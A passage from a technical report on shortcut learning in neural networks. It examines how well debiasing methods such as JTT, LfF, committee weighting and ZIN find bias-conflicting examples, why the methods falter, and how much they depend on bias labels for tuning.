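How easy a cue is for a network also depends on what the network has learned before. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this to spoken language. People tend to minimise effort when they speak, but the effort a word takes depends on their speech organs and their experience of the language as well as on the word's length. A network's architecture corresponds to the speech organs, and its earlier training data to the experience of the language.

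Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialised networks on images that joined the target, a truck or automobile, to a second image that served as the bias. The second image showed a 0 or 1, a 7 or 9 (which are harder to tell apart), or a dress or coat. The randomly initialised networks did worse when the bias was easier. The choice of bias had little effect on a pretrained ResNet-50, which relied little on the bias at any stage. One likely reason is that a linear classifier can often predict the target from pretrained features before any further training. On Waterbirds, a randomly initialised network did not learn to recognise the birds.

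An auxiliary model can still be useful when its overall reliance on the bias is weak. Suppose a pretrained network is right on 95% of aligned images and 75% of conflicting ones, which gives it a bias score of only 0.2. Among 10,000 images with 95% aligned, it would misclassify 475 aligned images and 125 conflicting ones. Conflicting images would make up 21% of its errors, compared with 5% of the data. This may be why JTT improved results on Waterbirds with pretrained networks. It also suggests pairing an auxiliary model that starts from random weights with a pretrained main model, since the auxiliary model would then have less access to the target. Qiu and colleagues did not test this combination.

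Pretraining can also make a bias an easier cue. CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions collected from the web, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on images of cartons when Li and colleagues added a watermark to them. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but its pretraining data also contain watermarked cartons.

Pretraining on more data helped with some cues and hurt with others. Li and colleagues compared a transformer trained on ImageNet with SWAG, a transformer of the same size pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only a new last layer, SWAG lost 19.8 points on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, compared with 50.4 for the ImageNet model. But it lost 10.4 points when the background changed, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet model. When they trained all of SWAG's layers on ImageNet, it lost only 4.4 points on changed backgrounds. How much a pretrained network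 relies on a bias can therefore depend on how much of the network its designers retrain.

Large pretrained models still have the problem, as Mertia and colleagues' 2026 results with CLIP on UrbanCars showed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that it remains unclear how to remove shortcuts when a model is trained on general data and then on a small specialised dataset. An auxiliary model trained only on the specialised dataset could learn the correlations there, but it might not reveal a bias that the main model acquired during pretraining.

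### How much harm a harder bias does

Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods only need to detect biases that are easier to learn than the target, because harder ones do no serious harm.

Nam and colleagues' swap of digits and colours supports this. The joined images do too, at least for networks that start from random weights, since harder biases affected their final accuracy less. In both experiments the networks could recognise the target well, and a bias learned late adds little when that is the case.

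The reply doesn't cover biases that are only slightly easier to learn than the target. The 10-input staircase is easier than the 14-input one, and trucks are probably easier to tell from automobiles than cats are from dogs. These biases still reduced accuracy by 10 and 16 points, and the debiasing methods lowered it further. The harm declines gradually as a bias becomes harder to learn, but an auxiliary model can stop identifying the counterexamples while much of the harm remains.

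Popular benchmarks rarely test this range. Qiu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks favour the methods because their biases are much simpler than their targets. They also found that the methods selected counterexamples poorly on every natural dataset they tried, where the cues are harder to separate and some labels are ambiguous. Success on coloured digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on an unidentified bias, because the difficulty of that bias relative to the target is also unknown.

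## Whether the auxiliary model's errors are the counterexamples

Even when a network learns the bias first, its errors must still identify the counterexamples (premise 4), and training on those errors must produce the intended rule (premise 5). Researchers can test premise 4 on the benchmarks by hiding the bias labels during training, then using them to check what the error set contains.

### Precision and recall

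Let $E$ be the error set and $C$ the examples it ought to contain. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap C|}{|E|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap C|}{|C|}$$

With low precision, a method emphasises many examples it should have left alone. With low recall, it overlooks many examples it should have emphasised.

Liu and colleagues report both figures for *Just Train Twice* (JTT), where $C$ is the group on which standard training does worst. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

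| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of the training set | Error set's share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

The worst group is always more common in the error set than in the training data. It is 16 times as common on Waterbirds but only about twice as common on MultiNLI. A random 30% of MultiNLI would already contain 30% of the worst group.

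These precision figures are a little too harsh, because counterexamples from other groups count as mistakes. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. Together with the group sizes, those ratios imply an error set of about 257 images:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
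| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 56 | about 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 184 | about 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% |

By this count, the error set contains about half of the counterexamples in the data, and they make up a little under half of the set. The 87.5% recall applies only to the smallest group. Taken literally, premise 4 is false even on the dataset where JTT's error set is purest.

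### Why a rare class enters the error set

Waterbirds on water are the largest group in the Waterbirds error set, even though they fit the background rule. The first network misclassifies 13% of them but almost none of the landbirds on land, which also fit the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images.

A short calculation supports the suggestion. A network that has learned only the class frequencies assigns every image a 23% probability of showing a waterbird, or log odds of −1.2. If a patch of water adds 1.0 to the log odds, they rise only to −0.2, and the network still predicts "landbird". Equally strong evidence from a forest only reinforces that prediction. A briefly trained network therefore misclassifies the aligned waterbirds whose backgrounds are least obvious. On CelebA, where 15% of the faces have blond hair, the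 reported ratios imply that blond women make up about three quarters of the error set.

When Liu and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though these images look like impurities.

The weights suggest why. In the original data, waterbirds appear in 85% of the images with a water background and 2% of those with a land background. If every image in the error set counts 100 times, the best value on this dataset, waterbirds make up about 68% of the total weight of images with a water background and 56% for land, so the background is only weakly related to the type of bird. If the waterbirds on water are removed from the error set, their share for water drops to about 13%, while the share for land stays at 56%. A water background then predicts a landbird, and the main model can learn the bias in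 reverse.

Liu and colleagues also replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. JTT apparently depends on how many images from each group are in the set, not on which images they are.

### What impurity costs

In the example with 10,000 digits, suppose an auxiliary model misses 90 of the 100 conflicting images and 300 of the 9,900 aligned ones. Its error set has a recall of 90% and a precision of 23%. If each image in the error set counts 50 times, the conflicting images have a total weight of $90 \times 50 + 10 = 4{,}510$ and the aligned ones have $300 \times 50 + 9{,}600 = 24{,}600$. The conflicting images' share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 15%.

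A larger weight can't raise this share above 23%, the precision of the error set, so colour would still agree with the label in more than three quarters of the weighted data.

Whether the main model still prefers shape depends on which 300 aligned images the auxiliary model missed. If they have an unusual tint but perfectly clear handwriting, the shape rule is wrong on about 3% of the total weight, or 873, and the colour rule on 4,510, so training favours shape. Training favours colour if the missed images are instead the badly written digits that the shape rule also gets wrong, because the shape rule's loss is then close to 15,000. Increasing the weight on the emphasised images would not change this, since the shape rule fails on almost 300 of them and the colour rule on only 90.

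Aligned images that are hard to recognise are therefore the most damaging impurity in this example. They are also easy to collect by accident. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, point out that a network still misclassifies some aligned examples in its first passes over the data, and that even a low error rate produces many errors in such a large group. If 99% of the data is aligned, a 1% error rate on the aligned images adds almost as many images to the error set as there are counterexamples.

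If 1% of the digits have the wrong label, about 99 aligned images contradict the colour rule, and only half of the errors made by a perfect colour rule would be genuine counterexamples. The shape rule gets the mislabelled images wrong too, so training on them doesn't favour colour over shape, but it does encourage memorising, because no general rule fits them. If each image in the error set counts 50 times, a quarter of the total weight goes to mislabelled images.

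The remaining problem is that the auxiliary model stops making errors on counterexamples once it has memorised them. Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary network and one using generalised cross-entropy, the loss from *Learning from Failure* (LfF), on CelebA and UrbanCars for 30 epochs. Error rates fell in every group during training. On CelebA, the ordinary network made almost no errors on the conflicting training images by the end.

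Early stopping reduces memorising but leaves more aligned images in the error set, and several methods try to avoid this trade-off.

### Two auxiliary models and an average over training

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, train two auxiliary models with the same architecture and different random starting weights. For each example, they check whether each model gives the labelled class a probability above a threshold:

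- If both models do, both learn from the example as usual.
- If neither does, both skip it, because it may be a counterexample.
- If only one does, that model may have memorised a counterexample. It takes a gradient step in the opposite direction, to forget the example.

They call this peer-picking. They also average each example's score over all passes, where the score on each pass is 1 minus the two models' mean probability for the example's label. Suppose both models give a counterexample's label a probability of 0.05 in the first half of training and 0.95 in the second, after memorising it. At the end of training, the counterexample's score is 0.05, the same as for an ordinary aligned example. Its average over training is 0.5, so it still stands out.

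To compare scoring methods, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training examples by score and measured average precision, which is the precision of the ranking averaged over all levels of recall. A random ranking would get about 2% on their Colored MNIST data and 1% on their version of CelebA.

| Scoring method | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, end of training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
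| Ordinary network, stopped early as in JTT | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary network, averaged over passes | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, as in LfF | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, averaged over passes | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One model that learns only from confident examples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Two models with peer-picking, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

For an ordinary network, averaging does about as well as early stopping and does not require choosing a stopping point. The largest gain comes from averaging the scores of a network that already resists memorising. Adding a second model helps less, and going from two models to four raised the Colored MNIST score only from 98.8% to 99.0%.

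With a fixed cut-off at a score of 0.8, the method found counterexamples on this Colored MNIST dataset with a precision of 99.9% and a recall of 84.8%. Precision and recall were 77.7% and 65.2% on Waterbirds, and 79.1% and 50.0% on CelebA. The precision is much higher than JTT's, but the comparison isn't equal because Zhao and colleagues counted all counterexamples and balanced the classes in both datasets beforehand. Balancing removes the imbalance that brought aligned waterbirds into JTT's error set.

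Precision also falls as counterexamples become rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was 96.3% when 95% of the images were aligned and 76.0% when 99.5% were, although recall stayed between 92% and 95%. These percentages imply that the number of aligned images wrongly flagged fell only from about 90 to 75, while the number of real counterexamples fell from 2,500 to 250.

High precision alone isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues trained main models on the output of each scoring method, with cut-offs that kept precision above 90% on Colored MNIST. The ordinary network's final scores gave a recall of 0.8%, or about ten of the 1,200 counterexamples. Emphasising so few images left the main model with 49.2% accuracy, far below the 73.6% from standard training. Accuracy was 76.6% with a recall of 23.4%, and 89.5% with a recall of 84.8%.

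### An echo chamber for the auxiliary model

Hu and colleagues train a single auxiliary model to the end, but after each pass they halve the weight of every example it misclassifies. The next pass therefore depends more on examples the model already gets right, and the counterexamples eventually carry too little weight for the model to memorise. They compare this to an echo chamber, in which people hear only the opinions they already hold.

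Halving the weights too soon would hide examples that the network hasn't learned yet. The method therefore doesn't halve any weights in a class until the error rate on that class falls below a threshold, which was 30% on UrbanCars and 50% on two face datasets. The main model trains at the same time with the inverse weights, after a correction that gives each class the same total. An image that the auxiliary model has misclassified five times counts 32 times as much as one it has never misclassified. After 20 errors, the factor is about a million. The factor has no upper limit, and a mislabelled image can gain weight as quickly as a counterexample.

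The datasets had 8,000 training images and two biases. Each bias agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Every group was equally common in the test sets.

| Task | Standard, worst group | JTT, worst group | Echo chamber, worst group | Standard, average | Echo chamber, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 36.0% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 69.5% |
| CelebA, narrow eyes | 13.1% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
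| CelebA, arched eyebrows | 9.6% | 12.8% | 35.5% | 61.9% | 58.0% |
| UrbanCars | 19.2% | 33.3% | 48.5% | 60.6% | 63.2% |

Accuracy on the worst group improved in all four tasks, but average accuracy fell in two. On a balanced test set, a shortcut helps in some groups as much as it hurts in others, so giving it up would not by itself lower the average. The drop suggests that the main model also became worse at recognising smiles and eyebrows.

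The auxiliary model kept a high error rate on conflicting training images, as intended, but the change on conflicting test images was modest. On CelebA, the echo-chamber model classified 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% for an ordinary network and 68.4% with generalised cross-entropy. On UrbanCars, it classified 45.3% correctly, compared with 49.6% and 49.9%. The biases mislead on these images, so 65.5% accuracy on CelebA's two-way choice means that the model had learned something about smiles. The method prevents memorising much better than it prevents learning the target, so it repairs premise 4 more than premise 3.

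### A committee of biased classifiers

The share of counterexamples among a single auxiliary model's errors also depends partly on chance. Kim, Hwang and colleagues measured this share for single classifiers trained on CelebA in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*. It varied strongly with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, it differed by up to four percentage points depending on the random starting weights.

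They replace the single model with a committee, which had 40 members on CelebA. Each member learns from its own random sample of 300 images. Counterexamples are rare in such a sample, so most members pick up the bias, and a counterexample that one member memorises is usually absent from the samples of the others. If $c$ of the $m$ members classify an image correctly, its weight in the main model's training is

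$$w = \frac{1}{c/m + 0.02}$$

An image that all 40 members get right has a weight of 0.98. The weight is 1.9 if half of them get it right, 8.3 if four do, and 50 if none do. An image that only a few members get wrong, perhaps because of their training samples, gains little weight.

The committee also changes during training. Each member learns to match the main model's output on images outside its own sample. As the main model improves on some counterexamples, the committee does too, and those counterexamples get less weight. JTT's accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues updated its error set often. Updating the committee helps, perhaps because the weights it assigns change more gradually and each member still trains on the labels in its own biased sample.

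Kim and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of their method on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 38.5% with standard training, 64.1% when a single classifier's errors counted 50 times, 81.3% with the committee, and 85.5% when the committee also learned from the main model. The 64.1% and 81.3% results come from different weight formulas as well as different numbers of classifiers. But when Kim and colleagues varied only the size of the committee, accuracy was lowest with one member and rose until there were about 40 members. They acknowledge that random sampling makes the CelebA results fluctuate noticeably.

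### Unbiased data and very rare counterexamples

Someone who doesn't know what the bias in a dataset is may not know whether there is one. On unbiased data, an auxiliary model has no shortcut to learn, so its errors are just the hard examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour and digit were unrelated. Standard training reached 97.8% accuracy, their own method 96.8% and LfF 95.1%. These losses are small, but clean handwritten digits are a mild test. On data with many wrong labels, the hardest examples would include the mislabelled ones, and emphasising them should reduce accuracy more.

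At the other extreme, Zhao and colleagues left only 180, 60 or 30 counterexamples among the 60,000 training images. The two debiasing methods used the true bias labels, so detection was perfect and the test examined only premise 5. Gradient alignment is Zhao and colleagues' own way of weighting the examples.

| Counterexamples | Standard training | Fixed weights | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
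| 180 | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 60 | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

With 30 counterexamples, about three for each digit, fixed weights recover very little. Gradient alignment still reaches more than half, so how a method emphasises the counterexamples can matter as much as finding them. Neither method applies when there are no counterexamples.

### Why extra weight wears off

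Fixed weights also lose their effect over time. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared each method's accuracy after its best pass over the data with its accuracy after the last. Fixed weights and gradient alignment again used the true bias labels.

| Dataset | Standard, last pass | Fixed weights, best pass | Fixed weights, last pass | Gradient alignment, best pass | Gradient alignment, last pass |
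|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 98% aligned | 73.5% | 87.9% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 75.7% | 86.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| CelebA | 71.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

On Waterbirds, training with fixed weights scores only three points above standard training after the last pass, even though every counterexample had the right weight throughout. Nobody could reliably choose the best pass without unbiased test data, so the result after the last pass is the fairer measure when the bias is unknown.

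The network first learns the target and then drifts back towards the bias. Zhao and colleagues traced this to the network memorising the counterexamples, which it does quickly because there are so few. The counterexamples' gradients then shrink, and the aligned examples dominate training again. Zhao and colleagues cite Byrd and Lipton (2019) for the point that plain reweighting needs strong regularisation, such as early stopping, to work well.

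The logistic loss shows why a weight has so little lasting effect on a network that can fit every example. If the network already classifies an example correctly with a large margin $m$ (its output multiplied by the label), the example pushes on the output with force

$$w\,\sigma(-m) \approx w\,e^{-m}$$

A weight of 99 multiplies an example's gradient by 99, but an increase of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ in its margin cancels this. Without a penalty on large network weights, the margins keep growing as training continues, so a difference of 4.6 that is large when a typical margin is 5 becomes negligible when it reaches 50. The reweighted network therefore ends up close to the solution that standard training would have found. For a related reason, group DRO failed on networks that fitted all the training data.

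Gradient alignment recalculates the balance at every step. It multiplies the loss on the aligned examples by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} (1 - p)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} (1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the main model's probability for the correct label and $\gamma$ is a constant between 1 and 2. Take a batch of 251 aligned and 5 conflicting images, with $\gamma = 1$. While every $p$ is equal, $r$ is $5/251 \approx 0.02$, the same as a fixed weight. Later the network may have memorised the conflicting images, with $p = 0.99$, while the aligned ones are at 0.9. With fixed weights, the aligned images now push ten times as hard in total as the conflicting ones. Gradient alignment lowers $r$ to 0.002, which makes the two totals equal again.

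A network that has already learned the bias is harder to correct. On Colored MNIST with 98% aligned images, Zhao and colleagues trained a network for 100 passes on the aligned examples alone and then for 100 passes with gradient alignment. It reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a network trained with gradient alignment throughout. A network trained first on the counterexamples alone and then with gradient alignment reached 87.5%.

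There may also be too few counterexamples for a model to learn the target from, however well a method balances them. Zhao and colleagues added a task that needs no class labels, predicting how far an image has been rotated, so that the network could also learn about objects from the aligned images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99.5% aligned images, this raised accuracy at the last training pass from 34.3% to 44.5% with estimated bias labels, and from 32.8% to 45.6% with true ones. On this dataset, adding the task helped far more than replacing the estimated labels with true ones.

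### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Some of the ordinary accuracy lost in debiasing came from the bias, as with LfF on coloured digits. On a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a network trained on data with 99% aligned images classified 99.6% of aligned test images correctly, again about 20 points more than the 79.5% achieved after training on unbiased data.

Poor error sets lower average accuracy beyond the loss from giving up the bias. On CelebA, average accuracy is 95.6% for standard training, 92.9% for Group DRO, which is trained with the true group labels, and 88.0% for JTT. On MultiNLI the averages are 82.4%, 81.4% and 78.6%. Group DRO also has better worst-group accuracy than JTT on both datasets. Both methods give up the bias, so that can't explain the difference between them. A more likely cause on MultiNLI is that JTT's error set contains almost a third of the training data, most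 of it unrelated to the negation cue. On Waterbirds, where the error set is purer, the two methods' averages are almost equal.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that a network biased by standard training has often learned to represent the target anyway, and that retraining its last layer is enough to correct the bias. The discussion so far has assumed instead that the network must learn the target anew. If they are right, a network trained on Waterbirds already has features that respond to the bird, but its last layer gives too much weight to the features that respond to the background. Their method, deep feature reweighting, fits a new last layer on group-balanced data, and it did slightly better than Group DRO on Waterbirds.

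If this is right, emphasis only has to change how the last layer combines existing features, rather than teach the network what a waterbird looks like from 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. Changing the last layer involves far fewer parameters, which leaves less room for memorising.

The committee experiments fit this picture. Kim and colleagues trained only two small layers on top of fixed features. The features came from self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels and so can't pick up the correlation between gender and hair colour from them. Standard training on these features gave a worst-group accuracy of only 38.5% on CelebA, while the committee's weights raised it to 85.5%. The features therefore already contained the information about hair colour, but the classifier from standard training didn't make use of it.

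On other datasets, most of the accuracy came from the self-supervised features, and finding counterexamples added less than two points on each. An ordinary classifier on these features reached 60.88% on the conflicting images of BAR, the set of actions in unusual places, and the committee raised this to 62.03%. LfF, without such features, reached 48.15%. On NICO, which shows animals in varying surroundings, the committee improved test accuracy from 52.24% to 52.84%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network misclassifies, it improved accuracy from 34.21% to 35.97%.

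A new last layer can't recover information that the features have lost. Refitting the last layer restored only part of the lost accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' experiment with staircase functions and in Du's with digits beside photographs. The harder the classes are to tell apart without the bias, the less a network trained with it seems to learn about how they differ, which leaves less for the last layer to use.

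## What still has to be known about the bias

These methods still require some knowledge of the bias, even though they use an auxiliary model's errors in place of bias labels during training. Someone has to decide whether the cue the auxiliary model learned is the unwanted one, and choose the settings under which the method works.

### The reviewer's objection

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning from Failure* (LfF) objected to the claim that the method needs no human knowledge. To use it on coloured digits, a person has to know that colour is unwanted for the task and that networks learn colour faster than shape. Someone who wanted a colour classifier would have to treat the same images the opposite way. The reviewer agreed that the algorithm does not depend on the type of bias, and counted this as an advantage over some earlier methods.

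Nam and colleagues conceded the main point. They replied that LfF uses yes-or-no knowledge about the bias, namely that the network learns it faster than the target in the given setting. This takes far less work to obtain than a bias label for every image, and it is less specific than knowing that the bias is a texture. But if nobody has noticed the bias, no one can check whether the network learns it faster, so that remains an assumption.

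The reviewer also argued that human knowledge enters through evaluation, because researchers test designs on datasets whose bias they know and keep the ones that do well. Nam and colleagues answered that they had taken most settings from ordinary training and the value of $q$ from Zhang and Sabuncu. But they also explained that they had treated colour as the bias because it is easier for an ordinary network to learn than the digit. Their benchmark therefore satisfied premise 1 by design, and success on it doesn't show how often unknown biases satisfy that premise.

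### Two worlds with the same data

Could a better method discover from the data alone which cue is the target? Take 10,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, in which red usually goes with the label 0 and green with the label 1. Colour agrees with the label in 99% of the images, and so does shape. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the images divide as follows:

| Images | Number | If shape is the target | If colour is the target |
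|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape both agree with the label | 9,801 | Ordinary example | Ordinary example |
| Only shape agrees | 99 | Counterexample | Wrong label |
| Only colour agrees | 99 | Wrong label | Counterexample |
| Neither agrees | 1 | Wrong label | Wrong label |

The same training set could have come from annotators who were labelling shape and made mistakes on 1% of the images, or from annotators who were labelling colour and made equally many mistakes. A method that uses only inputs and labels therefore cannot behave differently in the two cases.

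This limits what any such method can achieve. Suppose shape determines the correct label in one world and colour determines it in the other. On an unbiased test set, colour and shape indicate the same label for half the examples and different labels for the rest, where an answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. A classifier that uses shape scores 100% in the first world and 50% in the second, and no classifier can average more than 75% over the two.

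An auxiliary model would learn colour first in both worlds, and the main model would then learn shape in both. In the second world, the method would emphasise wrong labels and train the main model to ignore the target.

If the labels are known to contain no errors, the data are enough to identify the target cue. Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 9,900 images and shape in all 10,000. Colour can't be the target, because it fails on 100 correctly labelled images. All four combinations of colour and shape occur, so shape is the only rule based on these two cues that fits every image. A network that relied on colour could memorise the 100 exceptions, but it would still fail on about 1% of new images drawn in the same way, so ordinary held-out accuracy would be higher for the shape rule.

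Without that knowledge, perfect agreement with the label is not enough. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease from scans and are wrong in 1% of cases, and a clerk then stamps each diagnosis on the image. The stamp always matches the label, while the visible signs of disease match it only 99% of the time, yet the stamp is the shortcut. Real labels often contain errors too. Delzer and Bender point out that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

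### The impossibility theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *ZIN*. They consider data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each example came from. Features that directly cause the label are invariant, meaning their relation to the label is the same in every environment. The other features, which they call spurious, have a relation to the label that can change between environments. In this report's terms, the invariant features are the target and the spurious ones are the bias.

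Their example has two possible worlds with two equally large environments each. The table shows how often each cue agrees with the label.

| World | Environment | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the target | First | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is the target | Second | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is the target | First | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is the target | Second | 70% | 85% |

Once the environments are mixed, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both worlds. Each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both. Colour, the more reliable cue, is the target in one world and the bias in the other, so reliability doesn't show which cue is the bias. If the environment of each example were recorded, one could identify the target as the cue whose reliability stays constant across environments.

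According to the theorem, this ambiguity is general. For any distribution of inputs and labels $P(X, Y)$ that arises in this way, a different set of invariant features generates the same distribution with suitable noise, and this set includes at least some of the originally spurious features. The only condition is $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$, where $X_s$ stands for the spurious features, which presumably means that these features are related to the label. The ambiguity remains even when the data have no label errors, because the alternative explanation can include noise, as in the example of the stamp.

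Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each of the two worlds. The first is the two-class Colored MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels don't match the digit's shape. In the second, colour is the target and shape is the bias. In the test data, the bias agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They compared standard training and LfF with EIIL, which infers environments from a biased network, and with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

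| Method | Receives the true environments | Test accuracy, shape is the target | Test accuracy, colour is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Standard training and LfF relied mainly on colour in both datasets, and EIIL relied on shape in both, so each failed on one dataset. The method given the true environments did well on both. LfF's failure when shape is the target is surprising, since colour is the easier cue there. The many wrong labels may explain it, because many of the auxiliary model's errors are then mislabelled images, which the shape rule also gets wrong.

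The theorem allows debiasing without bias labels to succeed, but it implies that success depends on an assumption from outside the data. Lin and colleagues say that LfF, *Just Train Twice* (JTT) and the method that uses TinyBERT all assume that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the bias. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

### Extra information that removes the ambiguity

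Lin and colleagues then show that a different kind of record can take the place of bias labels. Many datasets store something else about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, uses this extra variable $Z$ to sort the examples into $K$ environments, two by default. It looks for the split that makes the classifier's features least stable, while training the features to remain stable under that split:

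$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ extracts the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\rho$ assigns examples to environments using $Z$. $R$ is the loss on all the data, and $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$. The classifier $\omega_k$ is fitted to environment $k$ alone. If these separate classifiers do better than the shared one, the features relate to the label differently across environments, and the term in brackets penalises this.

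The method finds the right features if $Z$ meets two conditions, given some further technical assumptions. The first is that $Z$ adds nothing about the label once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, whatever the split:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

The second is that for each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is some split that changes its relation to the label, by at least a constant $C > 0$:

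$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$$

In the world where shape is the target, suppose that $Z$ is the date and separates the two environments. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the mixed data, but an average of 0.595 bits within the environments. This small difference shows that colour is the bias, since knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits in both cases.

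Lin and colleagues also prove that the conditions are necessary for their method. If the first fails, the method leaves out some invariant features, and if the second fails, it includes some spurious ones. The first condition rules out splits that can depend freely on each example's input and label. Such a split could put every mislabelled image into one environment and the rest into another. Shape would then agree with the label 0% of the time in the first environment and 100% in the second, and would look less stable than colour. EIIL breaks the condition because it assigns each training example to an environment independently.

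On CelebA, they trained classifiers to recognise smiles in data where smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN didn't receive the gender labels, but it could use other attributes, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.58% with standard training and 44.38% with LfF. With ZIN it was 47.62% when $Z$ contained one attribute, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with the gender labels reached 75.03%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, and a smile can make cheekbones look higher, so the first condition probably doesn't hold exactly.

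The choice of $Z$ also mattered when Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, training on locations outside Africa and testing on Africa. Accuracy was 58.31% with standard training, 66.06% when ZIN used location, and 62.50% when it used climate. They say climate worked less well than location because it contains information about the land cover itself, which violates the first condition. ZIN's users therefore have to know how $Z$ is related to the label, even though they don't have to know what the bias is.

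### Tuning with bias labels

Even when the auxiliary model picks up the right cue, someone has to choose when to stop training it and how much weight to give its errors. Liu and colleagues chose these settings for each method by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with bias labels. They then chose them again by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require bias labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest current loss.

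| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Standard training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when the researchers tuned it by worst-group accuracy. When tuned by average accuracy instead, all three debiasing methods fell below these figures. Most of their gain therefore depends on bias labels in the validation set.

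Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because the colour rule scores higher than the shape rule on held-out data with the same correlation. A search for the highest average accuracy can set JTT's extra weight to 1, which turns the debiasing off. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy also tended to select longer training and a weaker penalty on large network weights. Both make it easier for a network to memorise the counterexamples.

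The labelled validation set can be small, though. They reduced it to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of its size and tuned JTT again each time:

| Dataset | Full set | One fifth | One tenth | One twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

The only large drop came with the smallest set for Waterbirds. The paper's caption places this drop on CelebA, but the reported numbers show it on Waterbirds. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth of CelebA's is 993. If blond men were as common in those 993 images as in the training set, there were about eight of them. Each one would then change the group's accuracy by 12.5 points, so the good result on CelebA may be partly due to luck.

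Labelling 119 images takes little time, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users must still know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, which may be difficult in real applications.

Some language studies used even more direct information about the bias. Unlike Utama and colleagues, Ghaddar and colleagues tuned their method on the challenge sets, including HANS. Their results show how well a method can do once someone has built a test for the bias.

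### Tuning without bias labels

Two methods from 2023 estimate groups for the validation data as well as the training data, so they need no bias labels for tuning.

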